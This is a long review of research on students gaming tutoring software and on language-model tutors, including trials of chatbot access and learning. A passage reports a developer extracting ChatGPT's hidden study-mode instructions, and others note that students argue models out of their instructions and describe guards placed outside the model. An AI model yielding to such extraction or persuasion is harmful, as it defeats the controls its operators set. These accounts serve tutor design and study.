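Students are "gaming the system" when they get right answers by exploiting the software's feedback and help instead of thinking about the material. Some guess quickly and systematically, typing 1, 2, 3, 4 or clicking every checkbox until the program accepts an answer. Others click through the hints. A Cognitive Tutor gives hints in several levels, starting with an explanation and usually ending with the answer, so these students can get the answer without reading the explanation.

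Students were gaming the system before the behavior had that name. Baker, in *Gaming the System*, traces the first report to 1973, when students worked at teletype machines. Between 10% and 40% of students game the system at least some of the time, according to *Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments*.

*Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) measured how gaming the tutor relates to learning. Seventy students aged about 12 to 14 took a two-period lesson on drawing scatterplots, with a test before and after. Observers watched one student at a time for 20 seconds, out of the corner of an eye, and recorded what the student was doing.

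| Behavior | Share of observations | Students seen doing it at least once | Correlation with final test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking about something else | 11% | 41% | −0.19 |
| Gaming the system | 3% | 24% | −0.38 |
| Doing nothing | 3% | 21% | −0.08 |
| Other solitary activity, such as surfing the web | 1% | 9% | −0.08 |

Only the correlation for gaming was statistically significant. If lost time were the main problem, chatting should have done more harm than gaming, because students spent nearly four times as long on it.

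Students who gamed also knew less to begin with, which could explain their low scores. The researchers therefore compared the eight heaviest gamers with 24 students who had started equally low and were never seen gaming. The gamers' scores rose from 8% to 44%, and the others' from 7% to 68%. With only eight students in one group, this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.10). However, the overall correlation was still −0.34 after adjusting for earlier knowledge and general achievement.

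Boredom is an unlikely cause, since heavy gamers spent about as much time on other distractions as everyone else. Baker and colleagues suggest that gamers may care more about finishing than about learning. Or they may game on the steps they find hardest, and then even a little gaming would remove the practice they most need. The study couldn't distinguish between these explanations, and it doesn't prove that gaming lowered scores.

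A patient student can game the tutor and reach the next lesson without learning the current one. The mastery rule should prevent this, because the tutor credits a skill only when the student gets a step right on the first try. But the tutor eventually runs out of new problems and repeats old ones, and teachers sometimes move students on early, as they did in RAND's trial.

### Detecting gaming in the logs

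Classroom observers are expensive, so Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2005), in *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts*, used classroom observations to train a program to find gaming in the tutor's logs. The program uses features such as how long an action took and how many errors the student had already made on that skill to estimate whether the action was gaming. It then adds up the estimates for each student.

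Some students gamed without any sign of poor learning, perhaps because they already knew the steps they rushed through. The researchers therefore trained the detector to find only the gaming that went with poor learning. Given one student who gamed this way and one who never gamed, it identified the gamer 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 76% of the time with a new group of students. But a detector trained on the scatterplot lesson was right only 55% of the time on a geometry lesson, no better than chance, although observers had noticed no real difference in how students gamed the two lessons.

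Baker and colleagues had seen students teach each other new ways to game, and warned that a detector will soon become useless if the tutor gives students an incentive to fool it. Some designers made gaming harder by adding a delay between hints or removing the final answer, but these changes also affect students who would have used the hints well. Changing the lesson may work better. In later work that Baker describes, researchers coded 79 ways tutor lessons can differ and found that a group of these features predicted a considerable part of the variation in gaming.

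### Too much help or too little

In 2000, Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger reported that students using a geometry tutor often skipped the explanatory hints to reach the last one, which stated the answer. They also found help avoidance, in which students kept making errors without asking for a hint. Both behaviors suggest that students are poor judges of when they need help, so a hint button alone won't get help to the students who need it. One remedy is for the tutor to offer hints without being asked. In a logic tutor, students who received hints when a program predicted they needed help went on to write shorter proofs in less time than a control group.

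The designer must still decide how much to tell students. Giving them information saves time and keeps them from floundering, but they may copy it without thinking. Withholding it makes them construct the answer themselves, which can strengthen their learning, but some will get stuck. Koedinger and Aleven named this the assistance dilemma in 2007 and regarded the right balance as an open problem.

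An invented example shows why no single balance suits everyone. Studying a worked example, which is a problem with its full solution written out, takes 2 minutes and adds 1.5 points to a later test. Attempting the problem adds 3 points in 2 minutes if the student solves it, but only 1 point in 6 minutes if the student gets stuck. If *p* is the chance of solving it, then over many problems:

**Points per minute from problems** = [ 3*p* + (1 − *p*) ] / [ 2*p* + 6(1 − *p*) ]

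| Chance of solving the problem | Points per minute, problems | Points per minute, worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 1.17 | 0.75 |

With these numbers, a tutor should show examples until the student can solve about 70% of the problems, then switch. The real crossover point depends on the subject and on how much getting stuck sets the student back, which nobody knows in advance.

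Research on worked examples partly supports this pattern. *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma* notes that many studies have found benefits, particularly for novices, because examples demand less of a student's limited mental resources than problems do. In three experiments that added examples to a computer tutor, students learned more efficiently than with the tutor alone. But when the paper compared several kinds of material, including solutions with errors for students to find and fix, it unexpectedly did not find that the best kind depended on prior knowledge. Prior knowledge is probably still a reasonable guide to how much help to give, but a designer should test when to switch from more help to less instead of assuming it.

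### Practice that looks worse and lasts longer

Practice scores can be a poor guide to learning even when students answer honestly. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments in which performance during practice did not match lasting learning, as in Atkinson's vocabulary experiment.

Rohrer and Taylor (2007) taught people to find the volumes of four unusual solids. One group did four problems on one solid before moving on to the next, and the other did the same kinds of problems in mixed order. The first group solved more problems during practice, but the mixed group solved more on a test a week later. A likely reason is that people who do four problems of the same kind in a row already know which formula to use, while mixed practice makes them choose, as the test did.

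Shea and Morgan (1979) found the same reversal with physical skills. Participants practiced three arm movements 18 times each. Those who practiced one movement at a time were faster during training, but those who practiced in random order were faster overall ten days later. Spreading practice over several days also tends to help. High-school students who studied French vocabulary for 10 minutes on each of three days did no better on an immediate test than students who studied for 30 minutes at once, but they remembered more a week later.

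Bjork calls such conditions "desirable difficulties." A difficulty is desirable only if it makes students do something useful, such as recalling a method or choosing between two. A confusing menu also lowers practice scores but teaches nothing, so a low score doesn't show whether a difficulty is desirable. A designer needs a delayed test to find out.

Students can also keep learning after their practice scores reach the maximum. In a 1929 experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, people studied lists of words until they could recall every one. Some then stopped, while others did the same number of study trials again. Those who did the extra trials remembered more words on tests up to 28 days later. Some of the practice that a mastery system would treat as unnecessary may therefore reduce forgetting, though it takes time that a student could spend on something new.

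### Feeling that one has learned

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, tested whether students can tell if they are learning. They studied 149 students in introductory physics at Harvard, randomly dividing each course into two groups for two class meetings. Each group had one polished lecture, in which the instructor solved sample problems, and one active class, in which students tried each problem in small groups before the instructor gave the same solution. The two groups took the formats in opposite order, with identical handouts and slides.

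At the end of each class, students rated how much they had learned and then took a 12-question test. Those in the active class scored 0.46 SD higher than the lecture group but rated their learning 0.56 SD lower. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average student in the active class was at about the 68th percentile of the lecture group on the test and the 29th on self-rated learning.

Smoothness seems to explain much of the gap. Students who rated the instructor as effective also felt they had learned more, and once the researchers controlled for that rating, the class format made no difference to that feeling. In interviews, students said "effective" meant clear, organized and smooth, and 15 of the 17 found the active classes disjointed. Language models also write smoothly, and developers train them partly on people's preferences, so students may rate an AI tutor highly for the same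 reason they rate a polished lecturer highly.

The test came right after class, so the experiment doesn't show which group remembered more a month later. The bias also isn't universal. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomized trial, students felt they had learned more from the active sessions. They had already finished a degree and a year of medical school, which may have made them better judges of their own learning. The Harvard data fit this explanation, since students who knew more physics had feelings of learning that matched their test scores more closely. Novices are the most likely to need a tutor, but their ratings are probably the least informative.

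Students may also change their minds. In a later Harvard course, an instructor spent 20 minutes near the start explaining why effort can feel like failure. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students said they felt better about the effectiveness of active classes. The course had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from students getting used to the format.

### Practicing without getting anywhere

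If a tutor withholds too much help instead of giving answers away, students can keep practicing a skill without mastering it. Joseph Beck and Yue Gong named this "wheel-spinning" in 2013, and defined it as failing to master a skill after ten opportunities to practice it. They found it in 31% of the student-skill pairs they examined in a Cognitive Tutor for algebra, and in 38% of those in ASSISTments.

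The mastery rule can cause the trap. With the knowledge-tracing parameters used earlier, the estimate for a student who alternates between right and wrong answers swings between about 0.30 and 0.69. It never reaches the 0.95 that the rule requires, so the program keeps assigning problems. If the student lacks some earlier skill, the real chance of learning from each problem may be close to zero.

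Rodrigo and Beck (2014), in *Understanding Wheel Spinning in the Context of Affective Factors*, studied students in the Philippines who used a scatterplot tutor. Their analysis suggests that confusion, but not boredom, causes wheel-spinning, and that wheel-spinning causes gaming. They inferred this from observations rather than an experiment, so the direction of causation is uncertain. If it is right, some students game the tutor because they are stuck and have no other way to proceed. Blocking the gaming would leave them stuck, and they would need a worked example, an easier prerequisite or a teacher.

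Ten failed attempts is a long time to wait before intervening. After a student's first three attempts, researchers working with ASSISTments data could already distinguish a student who would wheel-spin (keep practicing without mastering the skill) from one whose persistence would lead to mastery. Predictions were better after nine attempts.

### What each signal is worth

Tutor developers have four cheap signals to go on while they wait for a later test:

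| Signal | More informative when | Misleading when |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | they come on the first try, without help, on mixed problems | hints and repeated guesses count, or every problem needs the same method |
| Completion | finishing requires success on problems the student hasn't seen | problems repeat, guessing works, or a teacher moves the student on |
| Ratings | students know the subject well enough to judge, or the question is whether they will come back | novices compare a smooth explanation with hard work |
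| Time | very quick actions or long unsuccessful effort point to a problem | the developer treats total minutes as a measure of learning |

Some tutors treat three right answers in a row as mastery, but students can meet that rule by guessing. A student who guesses on two-option questions has a 51% chance of getting three in a row right within ten questions. With five options, the chance is 5% within ten questions and about 27% within 50. Some students who never learn the skill will therefore be missing from the count of wheel-spinning students.

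Of the four, first-try correctness is the best starting point, because hints and repeated guesses don't inflate it. But it doesn't measure forgetting, and it fails if the student can get answers outside the tutor. A trial in Turkish high schools later found a similar problem with a general chatbot, which raised students' practice scores but lowered their scores after it was taken away.

Combining signals makes gaming easier to detect. A student with many right answers, several very quick hint requests and few first-try successes is probably gaming the tutor. But students can also try to raise a combined score without learning. Baker and colleagues suggested an "effort meter" that teachers could use in grading, but acknowledged that it might reward students for persuading the software that they were trying to learn. It is harder to do well that way on a later test taken without the tutor.

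## What do language-model tutors leave out when they aim at good answers?

Developers train language models on signals they can collect immediately, such as a rater's opinion of a reply or a check of its final answer. *LearnLM* (2024), Google's report on adapting its Gemini model for teaching, describes today's AI systems as "tuned to present information by default". A tutor built on such a model also presents information by default, and it has no record of what the student knows.

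### How training selects a reply

In preference training, people read a conversation and compare or rate possible replies. Developers use these judgments to train a second network, the reward model, to predict how a person would score a reply. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. If a problem has a checkable answer, a program can score the replies instead.

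Either way, the score q(x, y) depends only on the conversation and the reply. Suppose two students each type "How do I solve 4x − 2 = 6?" One has solved dozens of similar equations and forgotten a step, while the other doesn't know what x stands for. If the model receives nothing else, the same reply scores highest for both students. Their chances on next week's test depend on the learner state, which isn't part of q.

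Raters can favor replies they expect to teach well, and experienced teachers probably do. Their scores then reflect how much they expect students to learn, but nobody checks that expectation against what students later do alone. Other raters will prefer a clear, complete solution. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that a model trained to be correct will usually give the full answer, while a good tutor often holds it back.

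### What a conversation lacks

A chatbot that a developer has simply told to act as a tutor lacks several things that the Cognitive Tutors had:

| | Cognitive Tutor | Chatbot told to tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Student model | An estimate for each skill, kept from one session to the next | The current conversation, and sometimes notes from earlier ones |
| Uncertainty | A probability that the student knows the skill | Text, with no probability attached |
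| Next problem | The program assigns problems until the student reaches the mastery threshold | The student brings the next question |
| Fading of help | Easier to arrange, because the program has an estimate of mastery | Left to the model's habits |

A tutor's uncertainty about what a student knows matters because one right answer is weak evidence. In the earlier knowledge-tracing example, a right answer raised the estimated probability that the student knew the skill to only 0.66 before the learning step. That is a good reason to set another problem, but a tutor that treats the answer as proof will move on. Letting students choose their own problems can also reduce learning. In Atkinson's vocabulary experiment, students who chose which words to study remembered fewer words a week later than students whose words the program chose.

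Developers can add the missing parts. *IntelliCode* (David and Ghosh, 2025) describes typical language-model tutors as single-turn assistants with no lasting record of the learner. David and Ghosh's programming tutor keeps a shared record of mastery estimates, misconceptions, review dates and engagement. Six specialized components use this record to give hints, choose topics and schedule reviews, among other tasks. David and Ghosh tested the tutor only on simulated students. Such records are still uncommon. Adak and colleagues found explicit learner modeling in 20 of the 88 studies they coded.

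### Removing the student's errors from the prompt

A student record is useful only if the tutor's replies depend on it. In *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, Borchers and Shou (2025) deleted parts of the record to test whether a language model's replies depended on them. They took 75 half-minute excerpts from the logs of ten children who had used Lynnette, a step-based tutor for linear equations, with a parent's help. For each excerpt, the model suggested messages the parent could send. The full prompt included the problem, any chat between parent and child, the child's right and wrong steps, Lynnette's suggested next step, the hints the child had seen and the knowledge components.

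Borchers and Shou then deleted one of five parts at a time and ran every version through three models, producing 1,350 replies. To compare the replies, they converted each one into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. The table shows how far each deletion moved the replies, in standard deviations above or below the distance expected by chance. A value of about 2 or more counts as evidence that the model was using the deleted part.

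| Deleted part | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right steps | −1.86 | 0.19 | −1.66 |
| Wrong steps | −1.21 | 2.36 | 0.33 |
| Suggested next step | −0.75 | −1.39 | −1.68 |
| Hints | −1.97 | −1.88 | −2.16 |
| Knowledge components | −2.00 | −1.37 | −1.90 |

Only one of the 15 results was significant: Llama 3 70B changed its advice when the child's errors were removed. Deleting the knowledge components, which are the basis of a Cognitive Tutor's student model, had no detectable effect on any language model.

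However, this test would miss a modest but useful adjustment. Borchers and Shou estimated chance by shuffling replies across all the excerpts, so a deletion counts only if it changes a reply more than switching to a different excerpt typically would. The parts of the prompt also overlapped, so a model could often infer a deleted skill name from the child's failed step. The results therefore suggest weak adaptation but do not prove that there was no adaptation. All three models date from 2024.

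Borchers and Shou also used a classifier, built to grade human tutors in training, to judge whether the replies were good teaching. It rated 68% of Llama 3 8B's responses to errors as good, compared with 55% of GPT-4o's and 47% of Llama 3 70B's. The margins of error were 11 to 14 points, so the ranking is uncertain, but Llama 3 8B, the smallest model, did well even though its advice was the most generic. When a child was stuck on 4x − 2 = 6 after reading several hints, it suggested asking what the child thought they should do next, a question that would suit almost any equation. A grader who judges only the style of a reply can therefore give high marks to a tutor that ignores the student.

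### Too much support and too little challenge

TutorMoments, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2026, tests whether tutors can tell when a student needs support and when they are ready for something harder. Zhang, Ross and colleagues built it from transcripts of online tutoring, almost all in math, between human tutors and students in grades 2 to 7 (*When Help is Unhelpful*). Experienced math teachers marked moments when the tutor had an important choice to make and described what each situation called for.

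The test uses 520 of these moments. Half called for scaffolding, which is temporary support such as breaking a problem into steps. The other half called for raising the demand, for example by asking for an explanation, setting a harder problem or letting the student work alone. At each moment, a language model takes over from the human tutor for three replies. Claude Opus 4.6 plays the student, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores the tutoring.

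Each model received one of two prompts. The plain prompt told it to "use everything you know about what makes great tutoring". The fuller prompt explained the trade-off between scaffolding, over-scaffolding (support that takes over thinking the student could do) and raising the demand. The table shows each tutor's success rate with the plain prompt, then with the fuller one.

| Tutor | Scaffolded suitably when needed | Raised the demand when appropriate | Avoided over-scaffolding |
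|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% → 86% | 21% → 83% | 46% → 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57% → 83% | 8% → 79% | 44% → 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% → 90% | 22% → 71% | 55% → 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% → 88% | 16% → 65% | 60% → 82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27% → 77% | 5% → 53% | 17% → 67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% → 71% | 9% → 49% | 38% → 62% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18% → 74% | 2% → 40% | 19% → 60% |
| Human tutors | 46% | 18% | 50% |

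With the plain prompt, every model raised the demand on the student in less than a quarter of the moments that called for it. Some of the scores were low because a tutor that raised the demand but also over-scaffolded got no credit. The human tutors did no better, but they are a weak standard because the researchers had asked teachers to flag moments that tutors handled badly.

Under both prompts, the models received the whole session up to the chosen moment, so a lack of information about the session doesn't explain the low scores. Their scores rose sharply once the prompt described the choice. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may conflict with good teaching. Their results fit that explanation but can't confirm it, because the researchers didn't vary the training.

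The fuller prompt fixed less than it appears to from the table. When the models raised the demand, they did so almost entirely by asking students to justify their answers, and most did this about three to five times as often as human tutors. The scoring also let a tutor scaffold and raise the demand in the same replay, so a model could score well by doing some of both in every replay. Claude Opus 4.8 may have done this. Its score for raising the demand quadrupled under the fuller prompt, but its mix of actions differed between the two kinds of moment only about as much as before.

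The scoring model is another weak point. On a separate set of transcripts, it detected only 55% of the times when teachers said a tutor had raised the demand. The scoring model, Claude Opus 4.8, was also one of the tutors, so it may favor its own replies. The study didn't test whether students learn more from a tutor that makes the choices these teachers recommend.

### What developers now instruct

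In 2025, three leading developers introduced modes designed to avoid giving students finished answers. Anthropic's Learning mode came first, in April. *Introducing Claude for Education* (Anthropic, 2025) describes its approach as "guiding rather than answering", with questions such as "How would you approach this problem?"

OpenAI followed in July with study mode, which was meant to help students "learn something—not just finish something" (*Introducing study mode*, 2025). It ran on written instructions that the model received along with the student's messages. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) got ChatGPT to reveal what appear to be those instructions. The main rule is "DO NOT DO THE USER'S WORK FOR THEM". The model is also supposed to ask about the student's goals or grade level if it doesn't know them, and to confirm after hard parts that the student can "restate or use the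 idea".

In August, Google released Guided Learning, which aims at deep understanding "instead of just getting answers", in the words of Google vice president Maureen Heymans (2025), in *Guided Learning in Gemini*. It draws on the LearnLM models, which Google measures against five principles, according to Google's *Evidence-Based Exemplar* (2025):

- inspire active learning;
- manage cognitive load, so that students don't have to take in too much at once;
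- deepen metacognition, which is students' awareness of their own thinking;
- stimulate curiosity;
- adapt to the learner.

A tutor can follow some of these principles through good conversational habits, but adapting to the learner requires estimating the learner's state. Often the student supplies that estimate. Northeastern University's *Using Claude Learning Mode to Study* advises students to explain what they have tried and where they are unsure. That helps students who know what they don't understand, but novices are often poor judges of their own learning.

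Heymans reports that better prompts alone were not enough to make a useful learning tool, so Google also changed the training. The LearnLM team began each training conversation with a different instruction about how to teach, and raters judged how well each reply followed it. The team then trained a reward model on those judgments. It had concluded that no single definition of good tutoring fits every subject, age and culture, so it left the definition to the teacher or developer who writes the instruction.

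This approach is flexible, but it rewards the model for following instructions, so the model will follow a teacher's instruction even if it is a poor way to teach fractions. In Google's evaluation, education experts preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Gemini model it was based on. Experienced tutors played the students in those conversations, so the evaluation shows what experts think of the teaching but didn't measure learning.

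### Why withholding answers is not a goal

LearnLM's report classes "do not reveal the answer" as a hard constraint, meaning a rule that a reply either keeps or breaks. With this rule, the tutor's task becomes:

**Answer objective with a rule** = highest E[ q(x, y) ] among replies *y* that don't reveal the answer

The rule excludes some replies, and the tutor still chooses among the rest by q. Neither the rule nor q includes the learner state. A tutor could respond to every message with "What do you think comes next?" and never break the rule, even if the student had been stuck for half an hour. The rule can also exclude the best reply, since a complete beginner may learn more from a full solution than from another question. Study mode's instruction to confirm that the student can use an idea is closer to a goal, but the tutor checks this in the same conversation, while the explanation is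 still on the screen.

Some designers place the control that withholds answers outside the language model, because students can often argue a model out of its instructions. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a tutor for two university data structures courses. The tutor has eight levels of help, ranging from encouragement alone to the full solution. The levels in between include a leading question, a worked example on a different problem, and pseudocode with gaps.

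Before each reply, an ordinary program uses the student's mastery record to limit how much help the tutor can give. The program never reads the student's message, so nothing the student writes there can raise the limit. The limit is lower for students with higher mastery, which restores the fading of help that a plain chatbot lacks. A filter then removes solution code, and another language model checks risky replies.

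Pisan tested the tutor on about two dozen scripted messages per run. In the first run, the checking model sent back 43% of the replies to honest requests for help, and about 77% of replies stayed within the permitted level. After several rounds of changes, those figures were 0% and 100%. As Pisan fixed the obvious leaks, subtler ones appeared. For example, the tutor stopped writing code but named the exact bug in words.

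In one of the failures, a student with high mastery submitted faulty code but was allowed so little help that the tutor couldn't give a useful hint. The mastery record showed that the student generally knew the material, but not that the student was stuck on this program. Pisan raised the minimum level of help for such requests.

Pisan does not claim that the tutor affects learning, and a tutor could meet all four criteria for release without teaching anything. The criteria were that the tutor leaks no solutions, rarely blocks honest requests, stays within the permitted level and keeps its exams secure.

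### Memory instead of a student model

Human tutors rarely keep a table of probabilities, and a language model that can read months of past conversations may not need one either. It could notice that a student keeps dropping minus signs or hasn't mentioned fractions since March. OpenAI says its study mode already adapts to the student partly through memory of earlier chats.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems with lasting memory, describes both approaches. TutorLLM uses a knowledge-tracing model to estimate what each student knows, while DeepTutor keeps a memory that it updates with what it observes. If a student goes a summer without practice, a knowledge-tracing model that allows for forgetting will lower its estimate, but a note that the student "can factor quadratics" will stay the same until something prompts the tutor to revise it. The note also needs to record whether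 the student did the factoring alone or with the tutor's help.

The limited evidence so far mostly suggests that remembering a student's history is not enough for a tutor. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025) argues that language models can respond to context in the moment but don't build reliable models of how a student's knowledge develops. Adak and colleagues cite a study in which tutors told to keep to a student's proficiency level drifted away from it in long conversations. They also describe LongTutor, a benchmark for tutoring over long learning histories, which treats finding evidence in a student's history, diagnosing the student's current state, and teaching as separate tasks. A tutor can succeed at the first and still fail at the other two. *RegulaTutor* (2026) presents a tutor that writes out the links between a student's history, its interpretation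 of that history, and its teaching, so that people can inspect them.

TutorMoments gives some support to the view that language-model tutors don't need an explicit student model. Without one, the better models usually made the choice that teachers recommended once the prompt described the options. But each test covered a single session, so the results show little about whether a model can keep track of a student for months.

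Researchers could test this directly by asking the model, before each problem, how likely the student is to solve it alone. They could then compare its predictions with those of a knowledge-tracing model given the same records. The small language models that Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested did poorly at a similar task without further training on student data. The leading models of late 2026 might do much better. Testing students later, without help, would show whether the models' predictions lead to better teaching.

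### When a student only wants the answer

Students can usually turn these modes off. OpenAI lets users switch study mode on and off during a conversation, and Maginative's *Google Launches Guided Learning for Gemini, Joining the AI Tutor Arms Race* notes that students can easily return to direct answers in Gemini. This respects the user's choice, and a student may have a good reason to want a direct answer, such as checking finished work or getting one integral needed for a physics problem. But a tired student can also turn the mode off to skip the work that the assignment was meant to require.

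According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI automatically moves users it believes are under 18 to a version of ChatGPT that can detect an apparent attempt to shortcut homework and redirect the student to study mode. Teens or their parents can also set "Study Hours", during which study mode is on by default.

If a teen sets those hours on Sunday and asks for a finished essay on Tuesday, the two wishes conflict, and there is a fair case for following the one made with more thought. If a parent set the hours, a tutor that keeps to them puts the parent's wishes first, which is easier to justify for a 13-year-old than for a 17-year-old. In a class, the teacher has a claim too. Google's models give a developer's instructions precedence over the student's, and the teachers and developers Google consulted wanted those instructions to hold even when a student tries to get around them.

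Strict withholding also has a practical cost, because a student who gets no answer can open another chatbot. In an invented example, a student who works through a problem gains 10 points on a later unaided test. A student who gets a full explanation after one honest attempt gains 6, and a student who copies the answer from another chatbot gains nothing. If a strict tutor drives away a share *L* of its students, then:

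**Average gain with the strict tutor** = 10(1 − *L*)

The strict tutor is better than the more lenient one only if *L* is below 40%. For this reason, Pisan counts too much refusal as a failure and plans to measure how much friction students will tolerate before they abandon a guarded tutor.

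## Does open access to a chatbot help or harm later unaided work?

Several randomized trials gave some students open access to a chatbot and then tested everyone without it. Access often raised scores on the assisted work. Its effects on the unaided tests ranged from a clear loss to a gain that lasted a week, and much of the difference seems to depend on what students used the chatbot for.

### The Turkish high-school trial

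*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024; published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025) tested two math tutors built on GPT-4 with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute sessions covering roughly 15% of the semester's math curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students worked on practice problems and took a closed-book exam without laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted toward students' grades.

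The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period:

- The control group had the textbook and course notes, and no computer.
- The GPT Base group had a chat window like ChatGPT's. Its prompt contained the problem and told the model to tutor the student and follow the student's instructions.
- The GPT Tutor group had the same window, but its prompt told the model to give hints without the full solution and included notes from teachers on each problem.

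The table gives the control group's average scores, and for the other two groups that average plus the estimated effect.

| | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

Students scored 48% higher than the control group in practice with GPT Base and 127% higher with the guarded GPT Tutor. On the unaided exam, GPT Base students scored 17% lower than the control group, a loss of about 0.19 SD. GPT Tutor students scored 0.4 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 points lower to 2 points higher, so any gain in what they could do alone was too small to detect. The exam came right after the practice, so the trial didn't measure what students remembered later.

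*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the working-paper version, includes both prompts for an 11th-grade problem, which is to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The GPT Tutor prompt contained the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and the steps leading to it. If the student hadn't started, the model was supposed to ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. The prompt also worked like a small bug catalog for this problem. If the student said the slope was 2, the model had to warn them that the equation wasn't in slope-intercept form and that the slope was 2/3.

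Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor withheld solutions and had the teachers' notes. The trial can't show which of these differences prevented the loss.

### Did students use the chatbot as a crutch?

GPT Base could have lowered exam scores by teaching students wrong methods or by letting them skip practice. To tell these apart, the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It was right only 51% of the time, making logical errors in 42% of its answers and arithmetic errors in 8%.

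Two results from Bastani and colleagues suggest that students were copying GPT-4's answers. First, students did not score significantly lower on exam problems when GPT-4 had often used faulty logic on the matching practice problem. A drop would be expected if the harm came from learning wrong methods. Second, GPT-4's arithmetic errors lowered scores on the practice problems about as much as its logical errors did, although a student who was reading the solution should have caught the arithmetic errors more easily.

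The chat logs fit this explanation. GPT Base students mostly asked for the answer, while GPT Tutor students sent more messages and increasingly asked for help or offered attempts. But this evidence is indirect, and the chatbot's wrong answers may also have done harm, since its arithmetic errors had a negative estimated effect on exam scores that was close to significant. Students didn't notice the problem. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they would have otherwise.

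In the same analysis, the estimated gain in practice scores on problems where GPT-4 made no errors was 36 points with GPT Base and 34 with GPT Tutor. Most of the gap between the two tutors' practice scores therefore came from GPT-4's mistakes. A leading model of late 2026 would rarely get these problems wrong, so the two tutors might produce similar practice scores. On the problems where GPT-4 made no errors, the estimated exam loss with GPT Base was 3.5 points, which was not statistically significant on its own.

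### Learning a programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a larger loss among programmers. They asked 52 regular Python users to learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks, and half could use a GPT-4o assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

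According to InfoQ (2026), the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, a difference of 0.74 SD. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some participants took up to 11 minutes to write questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was largest on the debugging questions. Participants without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice for those questions.

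Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to sort the AI users into six patterns:

| How participants used the assistant | Participants | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
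| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, slightly above the group without AI, and the 12 in the last three averaged 33%. The groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations might have learned more under any conditions.

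Participants also had little reason to learn, because they received a flat $150 and instructions to finish as fast as they could. Anthropic, whose fellows program supported the work, describes them as mostly junior, but more than half reported at least seven years of coding experience. At every level of experience, the group without AI scored higher on average.

### Two trials in which access helped

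Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students in Berlin 25 minutes to study seven pages of an economics textbook. One group had only the text. Another could also question a GPT-4 tutor that drew on the text, and a third could use the tutor only after reading alone for 10 minutes. All then took a 25-question multiple-choice test without the text or the tutor, and earned €0.25 for each right answer.

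Together, the two groups with access scored 0.23 SD higher than the group with only the text. Unrestricted access gave a gain of 0.34 SD, while the 0.13 SD gain from delayed access was not significant. The researchers had predicted that the delay would help by making students read first, but students with unrestricted access read for almost six minutes before their first question, then asked more as they went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor appeared. The difference in scores between these two groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.066), so the trial suggests that the delay didn't help, but is weaker evidence that it did harm.

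Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested ordinary ChatGPT in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Half could use AI, and about 70% of those did. Everyone took a test without AI at the end of the session. About a week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay.

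| | Effect of AI access (SD) |
|---|---|
| First essay, with AI allowed | 0.34 |
| Test in the same session, without AI | 0.28 |
| Test a week later, without AI | 0.21 |
| Essay a week later, without AI | 0.24 |

These figures come from the October 2026 version of the paper. In July, Contractor and Reyes had reported a gain of 0.27 SD on both tests and little change in the quality of the first essay. Both versions describe the same experiment, so the effect sizes evidently depend somewhat on how the researchers process the data. In the July version, they also reported that students with AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, and estimated that cheating could account for about a third of the gain on that test.

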